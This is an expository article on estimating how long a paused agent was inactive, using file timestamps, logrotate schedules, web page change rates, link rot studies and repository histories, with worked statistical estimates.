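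Synchronisation programs can preserve modification times or replace them. By default, rsync, a widely used program for backups and mirrors, decides which files to transfer by comparing their sizes and modification times. Davison (2005) explains in *Rsync*, a reply on the program's mailing list, that it updates every file on each run unless the user asks it to preserve dates. After a nightly run without that option, all 200 files in a folder look as if they changed last night. Counting the files with new dates would then be useless as a yes/no check. The newest date would still be valid evidence, because the synchronisation did take place last night, and it would locate the end of the gap to within about a day.

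Git, the program behind most code repositories, sets a file's modification time to the moment it writes the file to disk. Narebski explains on Git's mailing list that it does not store the original file times, although each commit has its own date. In *Git enhancement request*, Wolfe (2018) asked for checked-out files to carry the dates of their commits. Other developers objected that build tools compare dates to decide what to rebuild. If switching back to an older version of a file also restored its old date, the build tool would treat the file as unchanged.

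If an agent's software fetches a fresh copy of a repository when work resumes, every file's modification time will be the time of resumption. A person reading those times might think the team had just rewritten the whole project. The agent should leave them out of its count of changes, but they do show what the machine's clock read when work resumed.

Some users reset the file dates afterwards. The tool *git warp time* does this using the repository's history, but it needs the complete history to set the dates correctly. If the copy contains only recent commits, old files look newer than they are.

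### What remains without dates

Removing the dates leaves a good deal of other evidence. For example, the archiving program tar can give every file in an archive the date 1 January 1970, as the GNU manual shows, but the files keep their names, sizes and contents.

A file's contents may include dates, such as the heading on a set of meeting notes. Comparing contents also reveals changes that modification times don't show. Git's documentation describes a file edited twice in quick succession without changing size. The second edit can leave the modification time unchanged too, so it is visible only in the contents.

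Sizes are useful for files that only grow. If a log usually grows by 2 MB a day and is now 8 MB larger, the best estimate is four days. You can count new file names directly if nobody has deleted any of the files.

Sequence numbers don't have that weakness. If the latest invoice in a folder was number 1040 before the pause and is number 1080 now, the company has issued forty invoices. The agent needs to see only the newest file name, so it can still count them if someone has moved the other 39 elsewhere. At ten invoices a day, the usual count estimate is four days, with an error of 16%.

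### How log rotation works

A program that runs for months would fill the disk with its log, so administrators "rotate" logs. They regularly set the current file aside, start a new one and delete the oldest. Logrotate is a common tool for this on Linux, and Troan, Brown and Kaluza (2024) describe it in its manual page, *logrotate(8)*. Suppose a company's server has a log called app.log, and the administrator has chosen daily rotation, compression and seven old files. A typical night goes as follows:

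1. Logrotate starts and checks a state file for the date of the last rotation.
2. If a rotation is due, it moves each old file up by one number, so that app.log.1.gz becomes app.log.2.gz.
3. It renames app.log to app.log.1 and creates an empty app.log.
4. It runs a command that makes the logging program close the old file and write to the new one.
5. It compresses the old file into app.log.1.gz. The administrator can postpone this until the next rotation, in case a program is still writing to the file.
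6. It deletes any file that had already gone through seven rotations.

Some programs cannot switch to a new file on command. For these, logrotate can copy the log and then empty the original, which may lose lines written between the two steps.

### From rotated files to a length of time

If the server rotates its log at midnight, the number of rotations is the number of midnights that have passed. The coding agent last read the log at 14:10 on Tuesday and finds on Thursday that it has rotated twice. The second midnight came 33 hours and 50 minutes after the last reading, and the third would have come after 57 hours and 50 minutes, so the gap must lie between those two figures. The agent doesn't need to know how busy the server was to work this out.

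If every point in this one-day window is equally likely, the middle is the best estimate and its standard error is 24/√12, or 6.9 hours. This error stays the same for longer gaps, as with the newest date. The agent needs no baseline period either, because a configuration file contains the schedule. If the agent does not know what time of day it last looked, the window widens to two days and the error to 9.8 hours.

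To count the rotations, the agent has to recognise a file it saw before. If the contents it knew as app.log are now in app.log.2.gz, the log has rotated twice. File names alone don't help because the folder contains the same names every morning. Software that compares a hash for each name would report every file as modified. The agent has to decompress the file before comparing it, because compression changes the hash.

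With a seven-file limit, this method can measure gaps of only about a week. The file that the agent knew as app.log survives seven rotations and disappears at the eighth. After that, the agent recognizes no file in the folder and can conclude only that the gap lasted more than seven days, since even a year's gap would leave the same set of names. Logs that rotate less often can measure longer gaps, but less precisely. One example in the manual keeps five weekly files, which can cover a gap of about five weeks with a standard error of two days.

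Dated file names remove the limit that numbered names put on the estimate. Logrotate can add the date of rotation to each file name instead of a number, so a log rotated just after midnight on Thursday, 1 October 2026 becomes app.log-20261001. The newest name gives both the calendar date and a minimum length for the gap, however many older files have been deleted. Another setting uses the previous day's date to match the messages in the log, which would make the same file app.log-20260930. An agent should check which setting the server uses, because misreading the name would make its estimate wrong by a day.

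Other settings can make the number of new files differ from the number of days. Logrotate accepts an "hourly" schedule, but most systems run the program only once a day, so the log still rotates daily. An agent that read the setting and found two new files would estimate two hours when the gap was two days. The administrator can also tell logrotate to skip empty logs. The number of new files is then the number of days with at least one message, which is a minimum for the gap. A forced rotation adds a file outside the daily schedule, so the count can overstate the gap.

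### Rotation by size

Logrotate can instead rotate a log once it exceeds a certain size, whatever the date. The number of new files then measures how much the program has written, so the agent needs to know how much the program usually writes per day to convert that number into time.

Suppose a log grows by 50 MB a day, the limit is 120 MB, and logrotate checks the size once a day. The log is 50 MB at the first check, 100 MB at the second and 150 MB at the third, so logrotate rotates it every third day. Four new files would therefore mean about twelve days, but dividing 120 MB by 50 MB gives 2.4 days per file, or 9.6 days in total. The agent can avoid this mistake by adding the decompressed sizes of the new files to the growth of the current one and dividing the total by 50 MB.

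The result is still an estimate based on a count, and it has the same weaknesses as any other. If a fault makes the program write ten times as many messages as usual, one day of logs will look like ten days.

Administrators can also combine size with a schedule. With a daily schedule and a minimum size, logrotate rotates a log only after a day has passed and the log is large enough, so there may be fewer new files than days. With a maximum size, it can rotate a log early if the log exceeds that size. If logrotate runs every hour, a busy afternoon could produce three new files.

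### When the machine writing the logs was stopped

Everything above assumes that the machine writing the logs kept running. That is reasonable for a company server, but an agent's own machine often stops when the agent does. No program then writes to the logs or rotates them, so the agent finds them as it left them.

Logrotate does not appear to catch up on rotations it missed while the machine was off. The manual does not cover this case directly, but by its rules the program checks only whether a rotation is due, and it normally rotates a log at most once a day. After ten days without power, a daily log would therefore gain one new file instead of ten, and an agent that counted files would estimate the gap as one day.

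Logs with different schedules can still narrow the estimate. A weekly log rotates on its usual weekday, normally Sunday, or as soon as seven days have passed since the last rotation. A monthly log rotates the first time logrotate runs in a new month. Suppose the machine stopped on Tuesday, 8 September 2026, two days after the last weekly rotation, and logrotate has run once since the restart. If the weekly log has rotated and the monthly log has not, that run took place between 13 and 30 September, so the machine was stopped for roughly five to twenty-two days.

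These rules all depend on the machine's date. If the operator restarts the machine with its clock still set to 8 September, none of the logs will rotate.

Timestamps inside the log can be far more precise, provided the clock is right. If a program writes a line every minute, and one line is dated 15:00 on Tuesday and the next 10:00 on Thursday, the machine was off for 43 hours, to within a minute or two. The agent does not have to subtract its own working time, because the break in the log covers only the time the machine was off.

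## Edited web pages

Web pages change when their owners edit them, not on a set schedule like rotating logs, so an agent estimating the length of a gap from pages needs to know how often such pages usually change. Researchers measured this mainly between 1999 and 2009.

### How often pages change

Most of the published rates come from five crawls. Cho and Garcia-Molina asked the owners of 400 popular sites for permission, then downloaded up to 3,000 pages a night from each of the 270 sites that remained. *How dynamic is the web?* (Brewington and Cybenko, 2000) used the records of a service that emailed people when pages they followed had changed. *A Large-Scale Study of the Evolution of Web Pages* (Fetterly, Manasse and colleagues) started at Yahoo's home page and followed links to 151 million pages. The last two crawls covered busier pages. *Microscale Evolution of Web Pages* (Grimes and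 O'Brien, 2008) used pages that Google already knew to change at least every two days on average. *The Web Changes Everything* (Adar, Teevan and colleagues, 2009) used pages chosen to match what people visit.

| Crawl | Pages | Visits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Garcia-Molina | 720,000 | Daily, February to June 1999 | 24% changed daily or faster, and 30% went four months or longer between changes |
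| Brewington and Cybenko | Over 2 million | Mostly every three days or less often, March to November 1999 | Of pages seen at least six times, 4% had changed at every visit and 56% never had |
| Fetterly and colleagues | 151 million | Weekly, 11 times, November 2002 to February 2003 | 65% of copies were identical to the previous one |
| Grimes and O'Brien | 29,000 fast pages | Hourly, at least 500 times in a row for most pages | Over half changed more often than every four hours on average |
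| Adar and colleagues | 55,000 visited pages | Hourly or more often | A large portion changed more than once an hour |

Brewington and Cybenko saw no change in 56% of pages, but they watched the average page for only 37 days. After correcting for this short observation period, they estimated an average of 138 days between changes. Cho's rough estimate was about four months, so the two 1999 crawls agree quite well on the average.

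The average is of little use for choosing pages because rates vary so much. In Cho and Garcia-Molina's sample, 42% of .com pages changed daily or faster, compared with 2% of .edu pages and 1% of government pages. Half the .com pages changed within 11 days, but it took almost four months for half the government pages to change. Warren, Wilkinson and López-Ortiz (2005), in *URL-Enhanced Adaptive Page-Refresh Models*, compared successive archived copies of 115,471 pages and found that news pages changed fastest and reference pages were among the slowest. Pages deep inside a site changed slightly less often than those near the top. Fetterly and colleagues found that large pages changed more often than small ones, and that a page's past changes were an excellent predictor of its future ones.

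All these rates are old, and there seems to be no survey of similar breadth from 2025 or 2026. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026), a study of repeated crawls, still cites the 2000 papers by Brewington and Cybenko and by Cho and Garcia-Molina. Crawlers that need current rates measure their own. Common Crawl (2026), which publishes a large collection of downloaded pages, says its crawler works out how fast particular pages change and visits the slow ones less and less often. An agent would do well to measure rates itself too, and use the old figures only for pages it has no history for.

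### After an hour, a day, a week and a month

Cho and Garcia-Molina's figures can show what a mixed collection of pages would look like after gaps of different lengths. They sorted pages into five classes by average time between changes, and the calculation needs one rate for each class. Cho used the slow end of each class in a calculation of his own, and assumed one change a year for pages that had not changed in four months. With those rates, the Poisson model gives these shares of changed pages:

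| Average time between changes | Share of pages | After an hour | After a day | After a week | After a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day or less | 24% | 4% | 63% | 99.9% | 100% |
| A day to a week | 15% | 0.6% | 13% | 63% | 99% |
| A week to a month | 15% | 0.1% | 3% | 21% | 63% |
| One to four months | 16% | 0.03% | 0.8% | 6% | 22% |
| Over four months | 30% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 2% | 8% |
| Whole sample | 100% | 1% | 18% | 38% | 54% |

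Yes/no checks work best on pages that change between about 0.7 and 3 times during the gap. For a one-hour gap, that means pages that change every 20 to 85 minutes, such as the front page of a busy news site. The range is 8 to 34 hours for a one-day gap, 2 to 10 days for a week, and 10 to 43 days for a month. A page that changes about once a day is therefore nearly useless for a month-long gap, because it will almost certainly have changed.

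A mixture of pages covers a much wider range of gaps. An agent that knows each page's rate could use 100 pages in the proportions above to estimate any gap between a day and a month to within about 25%, compared with 12% if every page had the ideal rate. For a gap of an hour, the mixture's error is about 95%, because only one page in a hundred will have changed.

The 1% for an hour is the least certain figure in the table, because a crawler that visits once a day cannot distinguish a page that changes daily from one that changes every minute. Grimes and O'Brien found that roughly a quarter of their fast pages changed hourly and roughly another quarter every four hours. If the same is true of the fastest class here, the share of the whole sample that changes within an hour rises to about 6%.

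The figure for a week agrees with an independent measurement by Fetterly and colleagues, who found that 35% of copies differed from the previous week's. The calculation is less accurate for longer gaps. It implies that half the sample should have changed after three weeks, but in Cho and Garcia-Molina's crawl this took about 50 days, even counting replaced pages as changed. For .com pages, the calculation gives about four days, but it took 11 in the crawl.

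One possible reason is that pages don't change at a steady rate. A page that someone edits daily for a month and then leaves alone has a high average rate, but it may sit unchanged for weeks before the editing starts. Whatever the cause, an agent that found half its pages changed would estimate a gap of three weeks from the average rates and seven weeks from the measured curve. It could avoid this error by recording, before any pause, what share of its own pages had changed after a day, a week and a month, and estimating the gap from that record. This wouldn't work for a gap longer than the period the record covers.

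### False changes

Two copies of a page can differ even if nobody edited it. The server may insert a different advertisement each time, put a new session code in every link, tailor the page to the visitor or rotate a list of recommended articles. Fetterly and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sun and colleagues downloaded 100,000 pages twice in immediate succession and compared the sizes of the pages and their embedded images. The two copies differed for 40% of the pages.

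An agent can measure this share, f, by fetching its pages twice in a row. A page then looks unchanged after a gap only if nobody edited it and the inserted material also stayed the same. If the two are independent, the share of pages that look unchanged is (1 − f)e^(−λT), so the corrected estimate for n pages of which X look changed is

estimated gap = −ln((1 − X/n)/(1 − f))/λ

Without the correction, the estimate is too long by −ln(1 − f)/λ, whatever the length of the gap. If pages change every four days and f is 40%, the error is two days, so a ten-second pause would look like two days.

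Subtracting the false share directly removes too much, because many of the pages with a new advertisement also had a real edit. For example, after a true gap of four days, 63% of these pages have really changed and 78% look changed. Subtracting 40 from 78 leaves 38%, which gives an estimate of 1.9 days.

Often the same pages differ every time the agent fetches them twice within seconds, and it can leave those pages out. If that reduces 100 pages to 60, the random error of the estimate grows by 29%. This test misses slower changes, such as an advertisement that rotates every hour, which would look the same in both copies and different after the pause. The agent should therefore repeat the test at longer intervals, on pages whose edits it can recognise.

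Another option is to compare less of the page. Fetterly and colleagues removed the formatting code, split the text into overlapping five-word sequences and compared a sample of 84 of these from each copy. In 9.2% of pairs, every sampled sequence matched although the full files differed, which suggests that only the formatting code had changed. These pairs were about a quarter of all those that differed. Grimes and O'Brien used fingerprints designed to be similar for similar pages, and ignored differences of fewer than six bits. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), a study of the pages that AI search tools cite, compares hashes of the human-readable text from one day to the next. This method detects a corrected price that a looser comparison might miss, but it also detects every change in a visitor counter.

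The agent has to use the same method of comparison before and after the pause. If it learned its rates from complete files and then compared only the text, it would miss the formatting changes. Using Fetterly and colleagues' figures, and assuming all pages change at the same rate, its estimate of the gap would be about 30% too short.

The most extreme false changes in that crawl came from Germany. Each week, 27% of pages with .de addresses underwent a large or complete change, compared with 3% of pages overall. The researchers traced much of this to a single machine that served over 15% of the German addresses in the sample. To lure search engines to a pornographic site, it composed new text for every request. It used more than 100,000 host names, so its pages looked like many independent sites. An agent that relied on such pages would find nearly all of them changed after even a few seconds.

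Some text on a page changes as time passes even if nobody edits it, such as today's date or the words "3 days ago" beside a post. If the agent filters out this text as noise when it compares versions, it loses the page's best evidence of the gap's length.

### Stale copies

Caches cause the opposite error. A cache is a stored copy of a page that a server, a search engine or the agent's own browsing tool returns instead of fetching it again. If the copy hasn't been refreshed since the agent last looked, the page will appear unchanged however long the gap was.

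Cho calculated how often this would happen with a search engine's copies. If a crawler refreshes a page at regular intervals of length I, the copy matches the live page for an average share of the time equal to

(1 − e^(−λI))/(λI)

With monthly refreshes, the copy of a page that changes daily is current 3% of the time, and the copy of a page that changes yearly is current 96%. Using the rates from his crawl, Cho predicted that 57% of a collection refreshed monthly would be current at any moment. The best schedule with the same number of downloads would raise this to 62%.

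That schedule is bad for an agent because it neglects the pages that change fastest, which the agent would need to measure a gap of a few hours. In one of Cho's examples, five pages change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and the crawler can make five downloads a day. It keeps the most copies current by never refreshing the page that changes five times a day, since a new copy would be out of date almost at once. A crawler like Common Crawl's, which visits slow pages less and less often, can also hold very old copies of pages that seldom change.

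A cache that refreshes on a schedule distorts the estimate of the gap in a predictable way. Suppose one refreshes every midnight. When the coding agent last looked, at 14:10 on Tuesday, it saw the page as it was at the start of Tuesday. When it looks again at 10:20 on Thursday, it sees the page as it was at the start of Thursday. The changes between the two copies accumulated over 48 hours, although the gap was 44 hours and 10 minutes. If the agent had resumed at 23:00 on Tuesday, it would have seen no changes.

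An agent may be able to recognise a cached copy because it lacks the changes that appear on every fetch even when nobody has edited the page, such as a new session code. If a page that normally has these changes comes back identical, the copy is probably old, and the agent should leave the page out instead of counting it as unchanged.

### How well single pages fit the Poisson model

Cho tested the model by plotting the intervals between changes for pages that changed every ten days on average. If changes follow a Poisson process, short intervals are the most common and longer ones become exponentially rarer. The plot matched this closely, as did another for pages that changed every twenty days on average. Cho pointed out that daily visits were too infrequent to test the model on pages that change very often, and that a four-month crawl was too short to test it on pages that change very rarely.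 He also pooled the intervals from many pages, so a few pages with regular schedules could have gone unnoticed.

Brewington and Cybenko fitted a model in which each page changes as a Poisson process with its own rate. The model matched the observed times between changes almost exactly above eight days, apart from small daily and weekly ripples. It fitted poorly below eight days because several changes between two visits looked like one. The two 1999 crawls therefore provide little information about the fast-changing pages that matter for estimating a gap of a few hours or days.

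Grimes and O'Brien's hourly visits fill part of this gap. Among pages that changed about once a day, far more intervals between changes lasted exactly 24 hours than the Poisson model predicts, presumably because software updates those pages at the same time each day. Nearly 20% of the sample fitted a regular hourly schedule better than a Poisson process. Some of these pages may not have been edited hourly, since a page that differs on every fetch will appear to change every hour if it is fetched hourly. Changes were also much rarer at night and on weekends. The researchers called the case for the model "somewhat inconclusive" because few pages fitted it strictly, but only a small portion departed from it significantly.

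An estimate from yes/no checks can be badly wrong when pages change on a regular schedule. Suppose 100 news pages all change at 6:00 every morning, so checking all of them gives no more information than checking one. The agent last reads them at 13:00 on Monday. If it returns at 5:00 on Tuesday, none has changed and the formula gives a gap of zero. If it returns at 6:30, all have changed and the formula gives infinity.

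An agent that knows the schedule can do much better. If the pages that change at 6:00 have changed and those that change at noon have not, the agent must have returned between 6:00 and 12:00 on Tuesday. To learn the schedule, it could visit each page at random times and check how long ago the page last changed. Brewington and Cybenko note that if a page changes at a fixed interval, these ages are spread evenly between zero and the length of that interval. If the changes follow a Poisson process, most of the ages are close to zero and longer ones are increasingly rare.

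### Pages that keep their history

Most pages show only their current version, so a reader can check only whether they have changed. A wiki article usually comes with a list of every edit and its exact time.

Avrachenkov and colleagues tested the Poisson model on a Wikipedia discussion page, "Template talk: Did you know", which received 4,043 edits between April and August 2020, or about 1.1 an hour. After four hours there is a 99% chance that the text has changed, so checking only whether it has changed cannot distinguish a gap of an afternoon from one of a month. The coding agent could estimate its 44-hour gap to within about six hours from the number of edits, or to within about 55 minutes from the time of the newest edit.

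The history also provides a baseline, even if the agent never read the page before the pause. If the model holds, the agent could estimate the edit rate to within 1.6% from those five months, and check the same list for bursts and quiet nights. For an ordinary page, it would need to have saved its own copies to have a comparable baseline.

Comparing a page's text also differs from counting its edits when an edit is later undone. Warren and colleagues mention that a page which changes and then changes back looks unchanged to anyone who compares only the first and last versions. On a wiki, if someone removes a vandal's edit an hour later, the text is the same as before, but the history has two more entries.

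Many ordinary pages fall between these extremes, because the server sends the date of the last change with the page. Brewington and Cybenko received such a date in about 65% of their observations. With 100 dated pages that each change every four days, the newest-date bound would be about an hour shorter than the true gap on average. The pages without dates were about twice as likely to have changed between visits, so the agent shouldn't apply a rate learned from dated pages to undated ones.

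Many sites also publish a sitemap, a file that lists their pages and often the date each one last changed, so an agent could check thousands of pages with one download. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025), by researchers including several at Google, treats sitemaps as a signal that is sometimes wrong. In a test on two sets of about a billion pages each, using the signals avoided 10–20% of the repeat downloads on sites that provided them, while keeping the stored copies just as fresh. The reduction depended on how reliable each site's signals were.

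Web servers often also send their current time with a page, and Brewington and Cybenko used this time where they could to record when they had visited. An agent that can see it knows the date as soon as the page loads, provided the server's clock is right and the response did not come from a cache.

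## Dead links

*Link rot* is the gradual failure of links as sites delete pages, move them or shut down. An agent could use it to estimate the length of a pause by testing a list of links beforehand, keeping the ones that work, and testing those again afterwards. The share that has died gives the gap through the same formula as any other yes/no check, with λ as the rate at which links die. Although a page can change many times, it usually disappears only once, so the yes/no check loses no information here. Researchers did not study link rot with paused agents in mind, so applying their figures this way is an inference.

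### How many links die

In *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) measured link rot for the Pew Research Center. They drew about 91,000 pages from Common Crawl's archive for each year from 2013 to 2023, using the March/April crawl where there was one, and tried to open them all between 12 October and 6 November 2023. They counted a page as gone if its domain name no longer led to a server, or if the server returned one of nine error codes, such as 404 ("not found") or 503 ("service unavailable"). They counted ambiguous cases as working.

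| Year of sample | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gone by October 2023 | 38% | 35% | 31% | 30% | 26% | 31% | 32% | 27% | 22% | 15% | 8% |

An agent needs to test its links before the pause so that it doesn't later count links that were already dead. In the same study, 11% of the reference links on Wikipedia pages were dead. An agent that assumed 1,000 such links all worked would find about 110 dead even after a very short pause, and at the rate worked out below it would infer a gap of more than two years.

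In April 2026 the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* found that 27% of Pew's general sample was dead, compared with Pew's own figure of 25%. The Archive counts every error code and failed connection as dead, which may explain the difference. It also collected 88,000 outside links from 2013 New York Times pages and found 40% dead, close to Pew's figure for that year.

The share of dead links is much higher in other collections. The Archive also reports on an Old Dominion University study in which 65% of 27.3 million addresses, some dating back to 1996, were dead in 2023. Garg, Alam and colleagues (2025) explain in *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine* that they reduced the share of addresses from popular domains, which gives small sites more weight.

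The newest measurement is *Where did the old web go?* (2026), by 0.mk, a link-shortening service used mostly in Macedonia. In August 2026 its operators followed 655,178 links that users had shortened between 2009 and 2014, and 76.7% did not load. About 75% of the addresses from 2013 failed, twice the share Pew found, and the three extra years explain only a small part of the difference. Many of the links that still worked led to giant sites such as YouTube and Wikipedia, while blogs, forums and local news sites had often disappeared.

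### Why a constant rate is wrong

Pew found 62% of the 2013 pages still working after about ten years. If links die at a constant rate, that rate is

λ = −ln(0.62)/10 ≈ 0.048 deaths per link per year

That is about one link in 21 each year. (The interval was really ten and a half years, which would give 0.046.)

The 2023 pages disappeared much faster. Eight percent were gone in about six and a half months, a rate of 0.15 a year. An agent that checked 1,000 links like these after six and a half months would find 80 dead. If it used the ten-year rate, it would estimate a gap of 21 months.

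At the other end of the table, the share of dead links rises only from 32% for 2019 to 38% for 2013, or about 0.015 deaths per link per year. Each sample contains different pages, and the 2017 sample has lost fewer than the two after it, so the changes from one sample to the next are unreliable. Other evidence also suggests that losses slow down, however. *Is This a Good Title?* (2010), a study of missing pages, cites a finding by Dellavalle and colleagues that 3.8% of references were inactive after three months, 10% after 15 months and 13% after 27. These figures imply annual rates of 0.15 over the first three months, 0.07 over the next year and 0.03 over the year after that.

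Pages may become less likely to disappear as they age, or the fragile ones may disappear first and leave the durable ones. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* favours the second explanation. It estimates the survival of domains in two ways, using Common Crawl's crawls from 2020 to 2025. The two estimates disagreed when the model used a single survival rate, but mostly agreed when it divided domains into a permanent core of about 40% and a short-lived remainder. The model assumes that the core never disappears, so the 40% is not a forecast.

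A constant rate of loss can still fit a particular collection well. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, found this for German university sites between 2013 and 2021. Each year 27% of addresses dropped out of the crawl, a continuous rate of 0.31, which is more than six times the Pew figure. Some of those addresses may still have worked after the crawler stopped finding them.

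McCown, Chan and colleagues came closest to testing dead links as a clock in *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine*. They took 4,387 links from articles published between 1995 and 2004 and tested them 72 times over 25 weeks. The number of dead links rose from 1,218 to 1,294, so a net 76 of the 3,169 working links died in just under six months. That is a rate of about 0.05 a year, very close to the ten-year Pew rate. Many of these links had already lasted for years, so they are a better guide to an agent's old bookmarks than to links it collected recently.

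### Which gaps dead links can measure

The table shows what an agent with 1,000 independent links could expect. Older links die at a rate of 0.048 a year. Fresh links follow Pew's newest samples and die at 0.15 a year for the first six months and 0.08 after that.

| Gap | Deaths among older links | Relative error | Deaths among fresh links | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 0.1 | 276% | 0.4 | 156% |
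| A week | 0.9 | 104% | 3 | 59% |
| A month | 4 | 50% | 12 | 28% |
| Three months | 12 | 29% | 37 | 17% |
| A year | 47 | 15% | 109 | 14% |

Among 1,000 older links, about one dies in a week, and there is a 40% chance that none do. The agent would need nearly 50,000 links to estimate a one-week gap to within 15%. For a one-year gap, 1,000 links are enough for that precision, which is an error of just under two months.

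Dead links are useless for estimating gaps of hours or days and can barely distinguish a week from a month. They become a fair guide at about three months and remain useful long after almost every frequently edited page has changed. If links die at a rate of 0.048 a year, a yes/no check of whether a link is dead would work best for a gap of 33 years.

Dead links can also expose a badly wrong date. If the agent's clock shows that one day has passed and 47 of its 1,000 links have really died, the clock is almost certainly wrong. If all 1,000 still work, the gap was probably shorter than about three weeks.

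A short baseline increases these errors. If the agent watched its older links for three months before the pause and saw 12 die, the error on a one-year gap would be 32% instead of 15%.

Social media posts disappear faster. Chapekis and colleagues followed 4.8 million tweets from spring 2023 and found that 1% vanished within an hour, 3% within a day, 10% within a week and 15% within a month. Suppose an agent saved 1,000 brand-new tweets just before it stopped and later found 100 missing. Its best estimate of the gap would be a week, with a range of about six to eleven days from chance variation alone. The rates come from one platform in one season, so the agent would need newer ones.

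An agent with access to the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public archive of web pages, has a better option than either. Every stored copy carries its capture time, so the current date must be at least as late as the newest copy. Garg and colleagues show a listing of 590,889 copies of one page, www.example.com, made between January 2002 and April 2023, an average of 76 a day. If the captures were evenly spread and the listing was up to date, the newest copy would be about 20 minutes old. However, capture rates can fall. The Irish Times' *The internet is deciding what to forget* (2026) cites a Nieman Lab report that the number of snapshots fell in the second half of 2025.

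### Links that only seem dead

Links die so rarely that a few temporary outages mistaken for deaths can ruin the estimate. If ten of the 1,000 older links are briefly down when the agent returns, counting them as dead adds two and a half months to the estimated gap.

McCown and colleagues saw many links fail and recover. On 10 October 2004 the number of failures jumped by 3.4%, mainly because two websites of the US National Science Foundation returned server errors. Even if the 3.4% is a share of only the links already dead, the jump was about 40 links, as many as normally died in three months. In *At Least 66.5% of Links to Sites in the Last 9 Years*, a study by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, Stox put temporary errors in a separate category, which made up 6.45% of the links.

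Links can also appear dead because of a problem with the agent's own machine. McCown and colleagues discarded three rounds of tests for this reason, and 0.mk's operators retried failed connections from a second network. If an agent resumes on a machine with stricter network rules, every link on its list may appear dead. It should first try a few sites that are almost certain to be running.

Retesting removes most temporary failures, and the agent can wait a week to do it, since that adds only about one real death per 1,000 older links. Longer absences are harder to handle. About 6% of the tweets in the Pew sample vanished and later came back, for example because someone made an account private and then public again. A single check would count any tweet missing at that moment as dead.

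Some sites block automated visitors but still serve people. Of the 492,620 distinct addresses that 0.mk tested, 29,663 returned a code that can mean "forbidden" or "too many requests". The agent can ignore sites that blocked it before the pause, since their links were never on its list. But if sites holding 6% of the links started blocking it during the pause, the estimate would be about 15 months too long. According to The Irish Times, some sites have begun to block even the Wayback Machine because they suspect that AI companies use it to copy their content. The agent should set aside links that return these codes instead of counting them as dead.

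### Links that only seem alive

Counting dead links as working makes the gap look too short. A program that reads only the status code makes this mistake with a *soft 404*, an error page that the server labels as a normal one. Neither Pew nor the Internet Archive looked for soft 404s.

A whole service can disappear while its web addresses still respond. The music site PureVolume has closed, but its domain still returned pages for 633 of the 653 addresses that 0.mk tested. The online magazine The Hairpin shut down in 2018. A buyer then filled its domain with AI-generated articles, and the domain now redirects to a gambling site. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) lists 148 research repositories whose web addresses still redirected visitors, although the interface that let other programs read their catalogues had failed.

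An agent can detect some soft 404s by requesting a made-up address on the same site. If the server returns a normal page for that address too, its other normal responses are weak evidence that a page still exists. Comparing the page with a saved copy catches more, but the agent then has to distinguish a replacement from an ordinary edit. The Library of Congress (2022) found that verifying a site's status takes some manual investigation, which may be impractical for a collection of over 58,000 starting addresses.

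Pew's rates leave out soft 404s, so an agent that detects them and still uses those rates will overestimate the gap.

### When a whole domain disappears

When a domain shuts down, all links to it break at once. Pew found that 25% of pages were gone, and 9 of those 25 percentage points came from domains that no longer worked.

Many links to one site can distort even a very large sample. In 2011 one 0.mk user created 83,398 links to a single tutorial site. Of that year's links, 92.5% failed to load when every address was counted, compared with 61.7% when each host was counted once. The lower figure is about the same as in 2010 and 2012.

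Suppose an agent's 1,000 older links come from 50 sites, with 20 links to each. Of the 47 links expected to die in a year, Pew's proportions imply that 30 would be single pages and 17 would be on lost domains. Each lost domain takes 20 links with it, so those 17 deaths represent an average of 0.85 lost domains. The variance of the total is about 30 + 0.85 × 20² = 370, which gives a dispersion factor of nearly 8 and a relative error of 41%, compared with 15% if links died independently. Counting each lost domain as one event reduces the error to about 18%, provided the agent also learned its rate by counting events. A list with only one link per site avoids the problem.

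Even sites on separate domains can close together if one organisation controls them. In 2025 Elon Musk's "department of government efficiency" began a project to eliminate up to 20% of US federal websites. If 100 of the agent's links led to different federal sites and 20 closed, the agent would add about five months to its estimate because of a single decision.

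## Commits and issues in repositories

A busy repository changes many times a day, so an agent can use it to measure gaps of hours or days, for which dead links are useless. Like a wiki article, a repository keeps its own history, which can serve as the baseline.

### What a repository shows after a gap

On Thursday, the coding agent finds more than new commits. On GitHub, the best-known site for hosting repositories, people open *issues*, which report bugs or ask for features, and *pull requests*, which propose commits for the main version of the code. Other people comment on both. Maintainers attach *tags*, usually version numbers, to particular commits and publish releases from those tags. Bots open pull requests too, typically to update a library that the project uses.

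| Trace | Dates | What remains if the dates are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | An author date and a committer date | Their number and order |
| Tags and releases | Usually the date of publication | Version numbers, which sometimes follow a schedule |
| Issues and pull requests | Opening and closing dates | Their serial numbers |
| Comments | Posting date | Their number and order, and any dates in the text |
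| Dependency updates | Same as other pull requests | The version numbers of the libraries |

GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single increasing sequence. If the newest was 512 on Tuesday and is 530 now, people and bots have opened eighteen more since then. The count is still correct if someone has deleted items in between.

Each commit has an identifier computed from its contents and the commit before it, rather than a serial number. The agent can use Git to list every commit that is in the current version's history but not in Tuesday's. This is safer than selecting commits dated after Tuesday, because a commit written last week may not reach the shared repository until Wednesday.

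Dependency updates can reveal a date even if the repository shows none. Suppose a bot has proposed moving a library from version 4.7.1 to 4.7.2. If the agent can look up the release date of 4.7.2, it knows that the present is later than that. Many bots also check for updates on a schedule, such as every Monday, which the agent can read in a configuration file. If the agent sees three weekly batches of updates, at least two weeks have passed since the first. More time may have passed, because a Monday with no new versions produces no batch.

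### Author dates and committer dates

The author date records when someone first made a commit, and the committer date records when someone last altered it. Flint, Chauhan and Dyer (2022), in *Pitfalls and Guidelines for Using Time-Based Git Data*, explain that the two are usually identical but several common commands update the committer date. In projects that exchange changes by email, the author date can be the time of the email, according to *The Sound of Silence* (2020), a study of the Linux kernel. Neither date records when the commit reached the shared repository.

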